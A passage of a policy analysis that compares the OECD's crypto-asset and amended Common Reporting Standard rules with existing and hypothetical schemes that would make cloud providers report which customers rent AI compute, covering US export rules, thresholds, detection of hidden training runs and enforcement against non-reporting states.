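The OECD's first draft would have made providers report the receiving wallet addresses automatically. EY's *OECD publishes final Crypto-Assets Reporting Framework and amendments to Common Reporting Standard* (2022) reports that this proposal raised the largest concerns about privacy and proportionality, and the OECD removed it. The objection was sound, because anyone who knows who owns a wallet can often follow all its past and future transactions. But the compromise works only if officials request the addresses, and many tax offices have struggled to follow up even the reports they already receive.

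### Changes to the CRS itself

The OECD amended the CRS at the same time, partly to cover electronic money. This is prepaid money in a single currency that the customer can redeem at face value at any time, such as the balance in some payment apps. A company that holds it for customers now counts as a depository institution, like a bank.

A stablecoin can qualify as electronic money only if regulation guarantees its redemption at face value. EY expects many current stablecoins to fail this test, and the CARF covers those that do.

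Electronic money is exempt from reporting if the balance averages no more than $10,000 over a rolling 90 days. Using an average prevents one large payment from triggering a report, but companies have to monitor the average continuously. The exemption seems to leave a gap, because someone could keep $9,000 with each of five companies and none of them would have to report it.

The amended CRS covers digital currencies issued by central banks. The institution that holds the currency for the customer reports it, so the central bank doesn't have to. The amended CRS also covers derivatives based on crypto-assets and stakes in funds that invest in crypto-assets. Where both the CRS and the CARF apply, for example to shares issued as tokens, countries can let institutions leave the sale proceeds out of the CRS report if the CARF report includes them.

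Banks must also add to their ordinary reports the type of each account, whether it is old or new, whether it is joint and how many joint holders it has, and the role of each controlling person. The OECD specifies that if a company's controlling person is both an owner and the senior manager, the bank reports that person as an owner.

### Who has adopted the new rules

Japan's National Tax Agency (2026) listed 76 jurisdictions with a planned date for their first crypto exchange as of 1 January 2026.

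| First exchange | Jurisdictions | Including |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 48 | Every EU member except Cyprus, the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil, the Cayman Islands |
| 2028 | 27 | Singapore, Hong Kong, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, the Bahamas |
| 2029 | 1 | The United States |
| No commitment | 5 | Argentina, El Salvador, Georgia, India, Vietnam |

The Global Forum had identified the last five as relevant to the CARF. Several large financial centres are in the 2028 group, so the first year's data will probably miss a good deal of trading.

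Some countries have already fallen behind. In June 2025, OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework* (2025) still listed Azerbaijan, Bermuda, Canada, Cyprus, Mexico and Switzerland as due to begin exchanging information in 2027. By the following January, all six had moved to 2028. Canada postponed the proposed start of its rules by a year, to January 2027, and expects the first returns from providers by early May 2028.

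Others kept their 2027 date but delayed parts of the work. The South African Revenue Service's *FAQs* mention an extension of up to a year beyond the original start of March 2026. The Cayman Islands moved the registration deadline for existing providers from 30 April 2026 to 31 January 2027 because the online portal wasn't ready (McLean, 2026, *CARF Registration Deadline Extended To 2027*).

Some jurisdictions are also late in adopting the amended CRS. Global Forum members had agreed to start exchanging information under it by 2027, with transitional arrangements, according to the OECD's *Global Forum celebrates 15 years of progress*. Hong Kong won't start until 2029. Its legislature passed the necessary law only in November 2026, and *Crypto reporting tax bill passed* (2026) gives 2028 as the year of Hong Kong's first exchange of crypto-asset information.

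The American date of 2029 is perhaps the most surprising, since the United States has stayed out of the CRS. But FATCA's 30% tax is little threat to a crypto exchange that owns no American securities, which may make a reciprocal arrangement more attractive to the United States. The country already has domestic rules for crypto brokers, and the information brokers collect under them is compatible with the CARF. However, it has not yet delivered the equal exchange it said it would work towards under FATCA, so 2029 is best treated as an intention.

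### Have users or providers moved?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many users or providers have moved because of the CARF, and it is early to expect one. In 2022, many firms and professional bodies warned the OECD that a country that stayed out of the CARF could gain an unfair advantage. EY thought licensing rules such as the EU's would limit this advantage, because they increasingly require providers to have a local presence, which brings them under the CARF.

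Savers reacted quickly to the Savings Directive, and coins are easier to move than bank deposits, so there is some reason to expect crypto-asset holders to respond too. Researchers may also find this response easier to observe than the earlier one, because the public ledger records transfers out of any wallets they can link to an exchange.

### Six years to add a new kind of reporter

The G20 asked the OECD to develop the framework in April 2021, according to *OECD Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework and Amendments to the Common Reporting Standard*, a page on the Dutch legal site BijzonderStrafrecht.nl. The OECD approved the rules on 26 August 2022. If the first exchanges happen on time in 2027, the process will have taken about six years. The CRS took four years, from the G20's endorsement in September 2013 to the first exchanges in September 2017, even though the OECD had no earlier global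 standard to copy.

The OECD drafted the crypto rules fairly quickly because it reused much of the CRS, including self-certification, the search for controlling persons and the five-year minimum for keeping records. A bank that also trades crypto can rely on the checks it has already made on new customers. The OECD had to write new rules on who reports, which country a provider belongs to and what it reports, and to explain how to value a coin that has no market price. If a customer swaps bitcoin for such a coin, the provider can give the new coin the value of the bitcoin.

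Most of the six years went on what came after the drafting. Banks had already built systems for FATCA when the CRS arrived, while many crypto businesses had never reported their customers to a tax authority. They did at least have a head start on identifying them, since the Financial Action Task Force had extended its money-laundering standards to crypto providers by 2019. (Cloud companies would start further back, because those standards don't require them to identify their customers.)

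The CARF also has its own multilateral agreement, so a country that already exchanges bank data must sign a second agreement, pass another law and choose its partners again. By late November 2025, 53 jurisdictions had signed the crypto agreement, according to The Block, while 116 were exchanging bank data. Switzerland sent bank data to 83 partners in 2025 and a year later had approved 57 partners for crypto data.

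## Rules and proposals for cloud providers to report on customers, 2021 to 2026

No country seems to make its cloud companies tell other governments which customers rent AI chips. The United States has come closest. It drafted a reporting rule in 2024 but never finished it, and in November 2026 it began requiring licences for chips going to data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Neither measure provides for sharing reports with other governments, but together they contain many of the parts a compute version of the CRS would need.

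### Counting compute

Training one of the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which normally have to be in one place and work together for weeks or months. Building a data centre for them is so expensive that many developers rent the chips from a cloud provider instead. A government that wants to know who is training large models can therefore start with the providers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that far fewer companies can supply compute on this scale than run banks.

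The amount of compute a customer uses is the product of four numbers:

FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × share in use × seconds

The share of capacity in use affects the total because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and uses 40% of their capacity for 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

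The provider already knows most of these numbers, because it bills customers by the chip and the hour. It can measure the share in use with counters on the chips, or estimate it less precisely from the electricity they draw. It can also assume that the chips were busy all the time, which gives an upper limit of 7.8 × 10^25. If a law applies only above 10^26, the provider can rule this customer out without looking at what the chips were doing.

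The total doesn't show whether the customer trained one large model, trained ten small ones or ran a chatbot for the public. Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to be fairly recognisable, because the chips work at a steady rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. In one set of experiments, software distinguished between kinds of AI work with 95% accuracy. But researchers had run most of that work themselves, and a 5% error rate may be too high when each mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator. A customer could also disguise a training run, probably by slowing it down.

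### Two early proposals

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, made one of the first detailed proposals for the American government to give cloud providers "know-your-customer" duties like those banks have under money-laundering law. Microsoft had already suggested the general idea. The duties would cover only the handful of customers whose compute use approached what had gone into the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, which by one estimate had cost $50 million to train.

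The provider would record the customer's name, registered office, directors and tax number, and identify anyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25% of it. It would check these details against official registers, ask what the compute was for, and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because nobody could tell where its money came from.

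Egan and Heim preferred this to banning Chinese customers from the cloud, partly because rented compute is easier to control than exported chips. The American government can't take back a chip once it is in China, but a cloud provider can see how much compute a customer is using and end their access at any time.

They also took two warnings from banking. American banks have to report transactions of more than $10,000 a day, so some customers split large transactions into smaller ones, and a developer could split its work between providers in the same way. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

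Heim and colleagues broadened the proposal the next year, giving providers four roles.

| Role | What the provider would do | How feasible it was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect models and data from theft | Adequate against ordinary hackers, but not against states |
| Record keeping | Keep information on customers and their use of chips | Easy, because providers already keep most of it |
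| Verifying | Check who the customer is, how much compute it uses and what kind of work it does | Probably feasible for large customers, but not for details of their code or data |
| Enforcing | Limit or cut off customers who break the rules | Easy for a whole account, but not for a particular model |

Under this scheme, a provider could either keep its records until a regulator asked for them or be required to report every large training run. Tax authorities faced much the same choice between exchanging information on request and exchanging it automatically.

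Both papers were written for a US government that seemed likely to adopt such rules. It has since dropped the AI part of its plan, and the customer checks it has introduced are mainly meant to keep chips from China.

### The American rule that never took effect

On 19 January 2021, President Trump issued the first American order on the subject, which was about hacking. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American companies to verify the identity of foreigners who rented computing power from them.

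President Biden's order of October 2023 added reporting on AI. Cloud providers would have to report any foreign customer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. American developers would report their own large training runs, and owners of computing clusters would report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 100,000 H100s. The developer with 10,000 chips would have been well below both thresholds.

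In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, published a draft rule to carry out the 2021 order and part of the 2023 one, titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). According to *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, an article by the law firm Baker Botts, the draft also covered foreign resellers of American providers' services. Providers would have had to identify every foreign customer, however little it rented. Critics thought this would do little to stop hackers, invade customers' privacy and make American providers less competitive. The criticism had some merit, since a customer who rents a server for a small website can't train a large model on it.

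President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting AI training. The 2021 order stayed in force, so BIS could still have finished the part on identifying customers. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the draft as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. BIS doesn't seem to have finished the rule since.

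### Customer checks as a condition of getting chips

American export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but BIS did not treat renting them out as an export. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand imported large numbers of the chips, and Chinese companies could apparently rent time on them. Chinese companies could thus use Southeast Asia roughly as European savers had once used Hong Kong and Singapore.

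Congress has tried to close the gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote use of chips from abroad, but would leave BIS to decide which customers and chips to cover. The Senate had not passed it by early December, when several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a weaker bill from June that would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, but a provider has little reason to report a customer that pays it millions of dollars.

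BIS has also attached customer checks to the sale of chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a rule of January 2026, allows exporters to apply for licences to sell chips to China, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter must explain how the buyer will screen its own customers, and give BIS a list of intended cloud users that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or have their head office or ultimate parent there. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass on a model trained on them to anyone the application didn't name. The application resembles a customer report, but the exporter files it once, before the chips arrive, and only the American government receives it.

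The November 2026 rule reaches much further. It took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China or certain other countries access to a large amount of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its head office in China.

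The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 doing 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At 40% use, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in Biden's order. The new rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the old one would have.

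National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the rule handles some obvious workarounds. Data centres that share work count as one, and renting through a middleman counts as renting. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre later starts renting them to Chinese companies. BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns the customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

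The new rule is more like FATCA than the CRS, because it reaches foreign data centres through their need for American chips, much as FATCA reached foreign banks through their American investments. It may be even harder to resist, because the Commerce Department can also punish countries that tolerate evasion. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions import restrictions as a possible punishment. Five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need licences for advanced chips in general, with an exception for American companies there.

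The rule's legal basis is less secure. BIS claims that a 2023 rule against exporting chips "for an entity" in China had always covered renting to Chinese companies. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* openly disbelieves this, since the 2023 rule didn't expressly say so and companies had relied on the narrower reading. In July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) still advised clients that export rules didn't generally control remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would therefore still be useful, because it would give BIS explicit authority. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill for this reason, but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

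Nvidia itself will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. It has also said that certain foreign cloud providers will have to use its technology for tracking where chips are. The location data could help a government find data centres whose operators report nothing.

### Rules elsewhere

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer with 10,000 chips would have to do this if it used them all to train one model that it meant to offer in the EU. But the rule relies on self-reporting, which worked badly for Danish income that nobody else reported. EU law also requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for a few hundred top AI chips, to report their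 energy use, but not who their customers are.

China makes companies register chatbots and similar public services with its internet regulator, which again puts the duty on the developer. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. These disclosures would show how much compute the country has, but not who rents it.

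The United Arab Emirates has accepted an American list of approved users. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), since July a shipment of advanced chips to the country has been exempt from licensing only if the buyer and every end user are on the list. The list includes government agencies, subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies and two local AI companies. The two local companies will lose their place in April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise or they "become US companies", a phrase the rule doesn't define. An approved list is simpler to run than a reporting system when there are few users, but it would be a poor way to supervise thousands of cloud customers.

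Draft treaties on AI go further. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published one that would cap the size of training runs and require monitoring of all but small clusters of AI chips. No government has adopted it.

### A compute version of the CRS

None of these rules requires a data centre's government to send reports to the customer's own government, as the CRS requires of a bank's government. The hypothetical scheme outlined below would. It assumes that a group of countries has agreed to ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP and wants to know whether its developers are renting chips abroad.

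| | Bank accounts under the CRS | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Banks, custodians, investment entities and some insurers | Operators of data centres with at least 80 H100s or the equivalent, and companies that resell their compute |
| Which customers | Residents of partner countries | Companies with their head office, or their ultimate parent's, in a partner country |
| Threshold | None for individuals | 10^24 FLOP in a year, or 750 H100s at any one time |
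| What the report contains | Identity, balance, income and sale proceeds | Identity, type and number of chips, chip-hours, FLOP, dates, purpose and who will receive the model |
| Looking behind companies | Only if the company is passive | Always |
| Who receives the report | The tax authority where the customer is resident | The AI authorities of the customer's and its parent's countries, with a copy to a joint body |
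| When | Once a year, up to nine months after the year ends | Within 30 days of crossing the threshold, then every three months |

Operators would report to the country where the data centre stands, as bank branches do. A data centre is harder to move than a company's registered office, so this rule should cause fewer disputes than crypto exchanges have. Operators would have to include chips that they or their affiliates use. Heim and colleagues make the same point about American rules, because a large technology company could otherwise avoid the rules by saying that it has no customer.

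A data centre operator that rents chips to a reseller often doesn't know who the final customer is. If the reseller is a reporting provider in a participating country, it could report that customer. Otherwise the operator would have to identify the customer. The CRS divides the work in the same way between banks and professionally managed investment entities. As under the CRS, how well this worked would depend on how well governments supervised small companies.

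The threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a hundredth of the assumed limit, so a developer would have to divide a forbidden training run among more than 100 providers to avoid every report. If the threshold were equal to the limit, two providers would be enough. At 40% utilization, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Most ordinary cloud customers would therefore stay out of the system. The smallest operators would too, because it takes about 80 H100s to supply that much compute in a year.

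The second threshold is for developers who switch providers quickly. A customer that rents 750 chips for 30 days uses only about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and could then take its half-trained model to another provider. For this reason, Heim and colleagues recommend measuring the rate of use as well as the total.

Suppose a Munich AI company sets up a subsidiary in Singapore. From January to March 2028 the subsidiary rents 10,000 H100s from a data centre in Malaysia, and all three countries take part in the scheme. The data centre's final report would contain the following.

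| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Customer | The Singapore subsidiary, with its address and registration number |
| Ultimate parent | The Munich company |
| Controlling person | The founder, who owns 60% of the Munich company |
| Chips | 10,000 H100s |
| Use | 21.6 million chip-hours, at a measured 40% |
| Estimated compute | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Purpose | Training one model, according to the customer; consistent with the pattern of use |
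| Who will receive the model | The Munich company |

Malaysia would send this information to both Singapore and Germany. If it applied the bank rules unchanged, it would treat the subsidiary as an active company and report it only to Singapore.

The timing would also have to change. The subsidiary would have more than 750 chips from its first day, so a first report could reach Germany around the end of January, while training was still under way. On the CRS's timetable, the report could arrive as late as September 2029, 18 months after training ended.

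German officials would then add up reports from different countries to see whether the company was approaching 10^26. They could do this only if every provider used the same identification number for the parent company. Missing taxpayer numbers made many FATCA reports hard to use, so a compute scheme should probably require providers to refuse service to large customers that don't supply one. Many companies already have a suitable number, the Legal Entity Identifier, which financial regulators use.

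Ownership tests would still miss some arrangements. If five developers each owned a fifth of a joint company, none would pass the 25% threshold, and a bank dealing with such a company might name its manager instead. The field recording who will receive the model is meant to catch this case, and resembles the condition in the January 2026 rule on chips for China. The five developers would have to identify themselves or make a false statement, which a prosecutor could at least use against them.

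Providers would not have to report code, training data or the model itself. The fields in the example don't require them, and providers generally can't see them without the customer's permission. But foreign officials would learn from the report how much compute a company was using and when, so it would need at least as much protection as bank data.

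## Whether compute can be reported as bank accounts are

Governments could probably get reports on rented compute from most large cloud companies, because there are few of them and their data centres are hard to hide. But the reports would be less useful than a bank's. They would show how many chips a customer used, but would not reliably show what for. Many developers would be reporting on themselves, and a state that hosted a forbidden training run could gain a lot by not reporting it.

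### What a provider can see

A bank reports the income that the tax office wants to tax. If a Singapore bank reports that a German resident earned S$4,000 of interest, Germany can tax that amount. An AI agreement would probably restrict training, but a cloud provider's bills show only how many chip-hours a customer used, not whether the customer used them for training.

Providers can narrow this down by monitoring the chips' activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine basic readings a second, such as power draw and memory use, from Nvidia chips during 1,404 runs of various jobs. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to code or data. On the hardest unfamiliar jobs, including disguised ones, accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

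The software also wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that weren't training. Suppose 1,000 large customers say they aren't training a model, and 20 of them are lying but haven't disguised their work. The software would catch nearly all of the 20 and wrongly flag about 30 others. A flag would be a poor basis for punishing anyone, but officials could easily question the 50 or so flagged companies.

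A customer who rents chips can't normally alter these readings, but the owner of the data centre might, so an inspector would want a meter that the owner doesn't control. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured electrical signals from a chip and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a single meter for a whole site. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes. Over a full day, it still detected at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they found, and in small experiments that disguise required 93 to 267% more compute. However, the power data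 were simulated, and the method can mistake other work with a similar rhythm for training.

Encryption can hide a customer's code and data from the provider, but it doesn't hide how much electricity the chips use. It would also keep the provider from checking details such as which data went into a model. Related technology might eventually let customers prove particular facts about their work without revealing the rest, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes.

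A more serious problem is that training is becoming harder to separate from ordinary use. According to the AI research institute Epoch AI, 90 to 99% of training compute went into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on later stages and on models that write training data for other models. A model writing training data may look to a provider much like one answering the public. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and use may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

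For now, usage patterns seem good enough for deciding whom to question. If they become less reliable, an agreement could limit a developer's total compute, which providers can count well. But that limit would also restrict how many people the developer could serve.

### Developers that own their data centres

Third-party reporting works because the bank and the taxpayer are separate parties. A developer that trains models in its own data centre has no third party to report its compute use.

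Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power available for computing at the largest sites. A separate Epoch AI table lists the sites' owners and users.

| Site | Power, November 2026 | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |

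All three have at least one outside customer. Meta's Prometheus, which was the largest site by computing capacity in late May, has none.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies that own enormous amounts. At the end of 2025, five leading developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, and OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 48% of this. The estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that about half of their compute came from outside providers.

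Outside providers aren't always independent, though. Heim and colleagues point to the financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI, and between Amazon and Anthropic, and warn of unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme.

For the other half, copying the CRS would amount to self-reporting. Private investment companies already report their own owners under the CRS, which is one of the standard's weaker parts. Inspectors who count chips and measure power use with their own meters would be a better model than banks.

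Governments also run data centres. The CRS exempts governments because no private person owns their money. That reason doesn't apply to compute, because a government could break an AI agreement as easily as a company could.

### Few customers and visible buildings

In other ways compute is much easier to supervise than money. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI has put the world total at 15 million H100 equivalents (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026).

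A customer needs about 80 H100s for a year to reach 10^24 FLOP, the reporting threshold in the hypothetical scheme above. Even if the world's chips were divided equally among such customers, there would be enough for fewer than 190,000 of them. The real number must be far smaller, because five developers used about two-fifths of the total. By comparison, tax authorities exchange data on 171 million accounts under the CRS, and many authorities struggle to use it.

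Large data centres are also hard to hide. The New Carlisle data centre can draw more electricity than San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI finds such sites through news reports, building permits and satellite images, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. It reports that about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Chip sales provide another check. If a country has bought 200,000 chips and its data centres report 120,000, officials know to ask about the other 80,000. Tax authorities had no comparable checks for secret bank accounts.

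Smaller sites are easier to miss. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. A site with 10,000 H100s would draw about 14 MW, well below the 100 MW or so at which Epoch AI normally starts tracking sites. The companies outside the top five own the equivalent of more than 4 million H100s, and Epoch AI can't say exactly who owns a significant minority of the world's chips. Outsiders could probably find every site able to perform 10^26 FLOP within a month, which takes about 100,000 H100s, but they could easily miss a site that would need nine months.

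### One training run, four providers

Suppose an agreement requires each compute provider to report any customer to which it supplies more than 10^25 FLOP. If a developer divides a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP equally among four providers, each supplies 7.5 × 10^24 and none has to report. Knowing who controls the customer doesn't help, because there are no reports to add up.

If the reporting threshold is 10^24, all four providers report. An authority that adds up the reports by controlling person will find the full 3 × 10^25, even if the developer used four subsidiaries. Egan and Heim also suggested that providers share information with one another to catch this. But the total will be wrong if the developer uses four companies, each with a different front man. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that any number of cloud customers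 may be working for one actor.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a fuller check. Providers would report each large job to a central body, including how fast it ran and how much data it exchanged with other jobs. The body would look for customers whose successive jobs add up to a large run, or whose simultaneous jobs exchange a lot of data. Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the computing that training needs. They don't test this on real customers. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can support the most advanced training, which is plausible for the largest runs but not for one that needs 10,000 chips.

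A high total doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules, either. The chips available to OpenAI at the end of 2025 could perform 3 × 10^25 operations in about 12 hours at 40% use. Leading developers would routinely pass any such threshold, mostly by serving customers and running experiments. Adding up reports is a good way to discover a developer nobody knew about, but to find a forbidden run at OpenAI, officials would also need to know what the chips were doing.

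Developers normally keep the chips for one run close together because the chips must exchange so much data. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from a computer model that a well-funded developer could spread a large run over many small sites, at a higher cost. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the parts of a run hardly needed to communicate. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, expect distributed training to be harder to detect, although they think export controls will remain relevant.

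Rahman recommends registering smaller clusters, tracking chips, examining company accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. Most of these measures would work without reports from cloud providers, which matters because a developer going to so much trouble would probably buy its own chips, much as a crypto owner can keep coins in their own wallet.

### How fast a report would have to be

If compute were reported on the CRS calendar, a provider would include a training run from January 2027 in its report for that year, and the customer's home state could receive the report as late as September 2028. A delay of 20 months does little harm in tax, because the home state can still collect what it is owed, usually with interest. But a developer that has finished training a forbidden model can use or copy it long before the report arrives.

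The time available depends on the number of chips. These figures again assume 40% use and the speed of an H100.

| Chips | Time to reach 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 87 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 9 days | 29 days |
| 690,000 (New Carlisle in March 2026) | 30 hours | 4 days |

Monthly reports would reveal the runs on 10,000 chips while they were still under way, but at New Carlisle even a weekly report could come too late. So for the largest sites, providers would have to give notice before a run starts.

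Cloud providers could often report compute before it is used, because customers have to say in advance how many chips they want and can reserve them for days or months. A provider could notify the customer's home country as soon as it signed a contract for 100,000 chips. Its billing system could then send figures on actual use every day.

Governments would need an office that reads the reports as they arrive, and someone with the power to stop a suspicious training run. Providers can easily cut off a customer, but the order would normally have to come from the country where the data centre is. If a Munich company were training a model in Malaysia, German officials would need a Malaysian decision within days, and nothing in the CRS works that fast.

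Faster reports would probably also contain more mistakes. A person should check the figures before anyone stops a run, because a misplaced decimal point could otherwise halt one that costs $43 million.

### Who wants the data

A country that receives bank data can use it to collect more tax. The government that loses money through evasion is also the one that receives the report, so it has a good reason to act on it.

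With compute, governments' interests are different. If a Munich company secretly trained a model above the agreed limit, other countries would bear much of the risk, while Germany might be pleased to have a more capable AI company. A report sent only to Germany could therefore reach the government with the least reason to act on it. A government may still want to enforce the limit because it thinks large models are dangerous or wants other countries to keep their promises. But relying on this would be unwise, so the scheme outlined above also sends every report to a joint body.

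The country that hosts a data centre may prefer not to share what it knows about the companies using it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes what the United States gains by leaving Chinese companies' access to American cloud services unregulated: the government can see some of what those companies are doing, American providers keep their market share, and Washington retains leverage for later.

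Heim and colleagues suggest that allies exchange information. Providers would report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, possibly on condition that this government shares information in return. This is close to the CRS, and it seems most likely to work between countries that host each other's developers, since both would receive useful information.

### Chips as leverage

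Restricting the supply of advanced chips is the closest equivalent for compute to FATCA's 30% tax. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" of countries that would get the best chips only if they supervised their cloud providers. The American rule of November 2026 already uses chip exports as leverage to obtain checks on customers.

Cutting off the supply of chips works more slowly than cutting off payments. A bank that broke its FATCA agreement would lose money on its next American dividend, while a data centre that stopped reporting would keep the chips it already had.

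The manufacturer could also refuse repairs, spare parts and software updates. This would hurt the operator, because chips break down and new models may need new software. But the operator could stockpile spare parts, take others from broken machines and keep using its old software, so its data centre would probably decline over years instead of stopping at once.

How much that matters depends on what the haven wants. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, if the owner of the largest site received no more chips, the site would have only an eighth of the record capacity after 21 months. This is a serious threat to a country that wants to compete with the leading developers, but a weak one to a country that only wants to break a fixed limit, because 100,000 old chips can still perform 10^26 operations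 in a month. More efficient methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds every year, according to estimates cited by Seferis and Fist.

A haven might also buy chips from someone else. Huawei makes AI chips, so an American threat would be weaker if Chinese manufacturers had enough to export. Nobody has similar leverage over the United States, which controls most of the compute an agreement would need to cover. Just Security, an American law and policy website, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at 14%. The United States could try to get full reports in return for partial ones, as it did under FATCA.

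### A haven that owns the data centre

The hardest case is a state that hosts the data centre, owns the provider and benefits from keeping the provider's customers secret. If such a state rented 100,000 H100s to foreign developers at $2 an hour each, and they were always in use, it would earn about $1.75 billion a year. A financial haven could fine its private banks for failing to report, but a fine on a state-owned provider would come out of the government's own money.

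Other countries could still learn a good deal. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes a group of methods that need little or no access to the suspected country. Satellite images could show the building, and sales records could show where the chips came from, but neither would reveal who was renting the chips.

The customer's home state may be able to find out about a run abroad. A 90-day run on 10,000 chips would cost about $43 million, and a Munich company would have to account for the money. Some of its employees would also know about the run. Germany could require its developers to declare the compute they use abroad, much as Americans must list their foreign accounts, and punish those who lie. This doesn't help if the developer also moves to the haven.

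Countries in the agreement could then borrow from the CRS, which makes banks identify the people who control managed funds in non-participating countries. They could assume that a data centre that did not report was using all its chips for a forbidden run, and stop supplying it. This would be harsh on a state that only hosts chatbots, but that state could clear itself by reporting its customers or admitting inspectors. The rule would work only if all the major chip suppliers applied it.

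### Trade secrets and national security

The Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance lets a country refuse to send information if doing so would reveal a trade secret or be contrary to public policy. A report on compute might well reveal a trade secret, which a bank balance seldom does. A competitor who learned that a company had begun using 100,000 chips in March, for example, could guess when its next model would appear.

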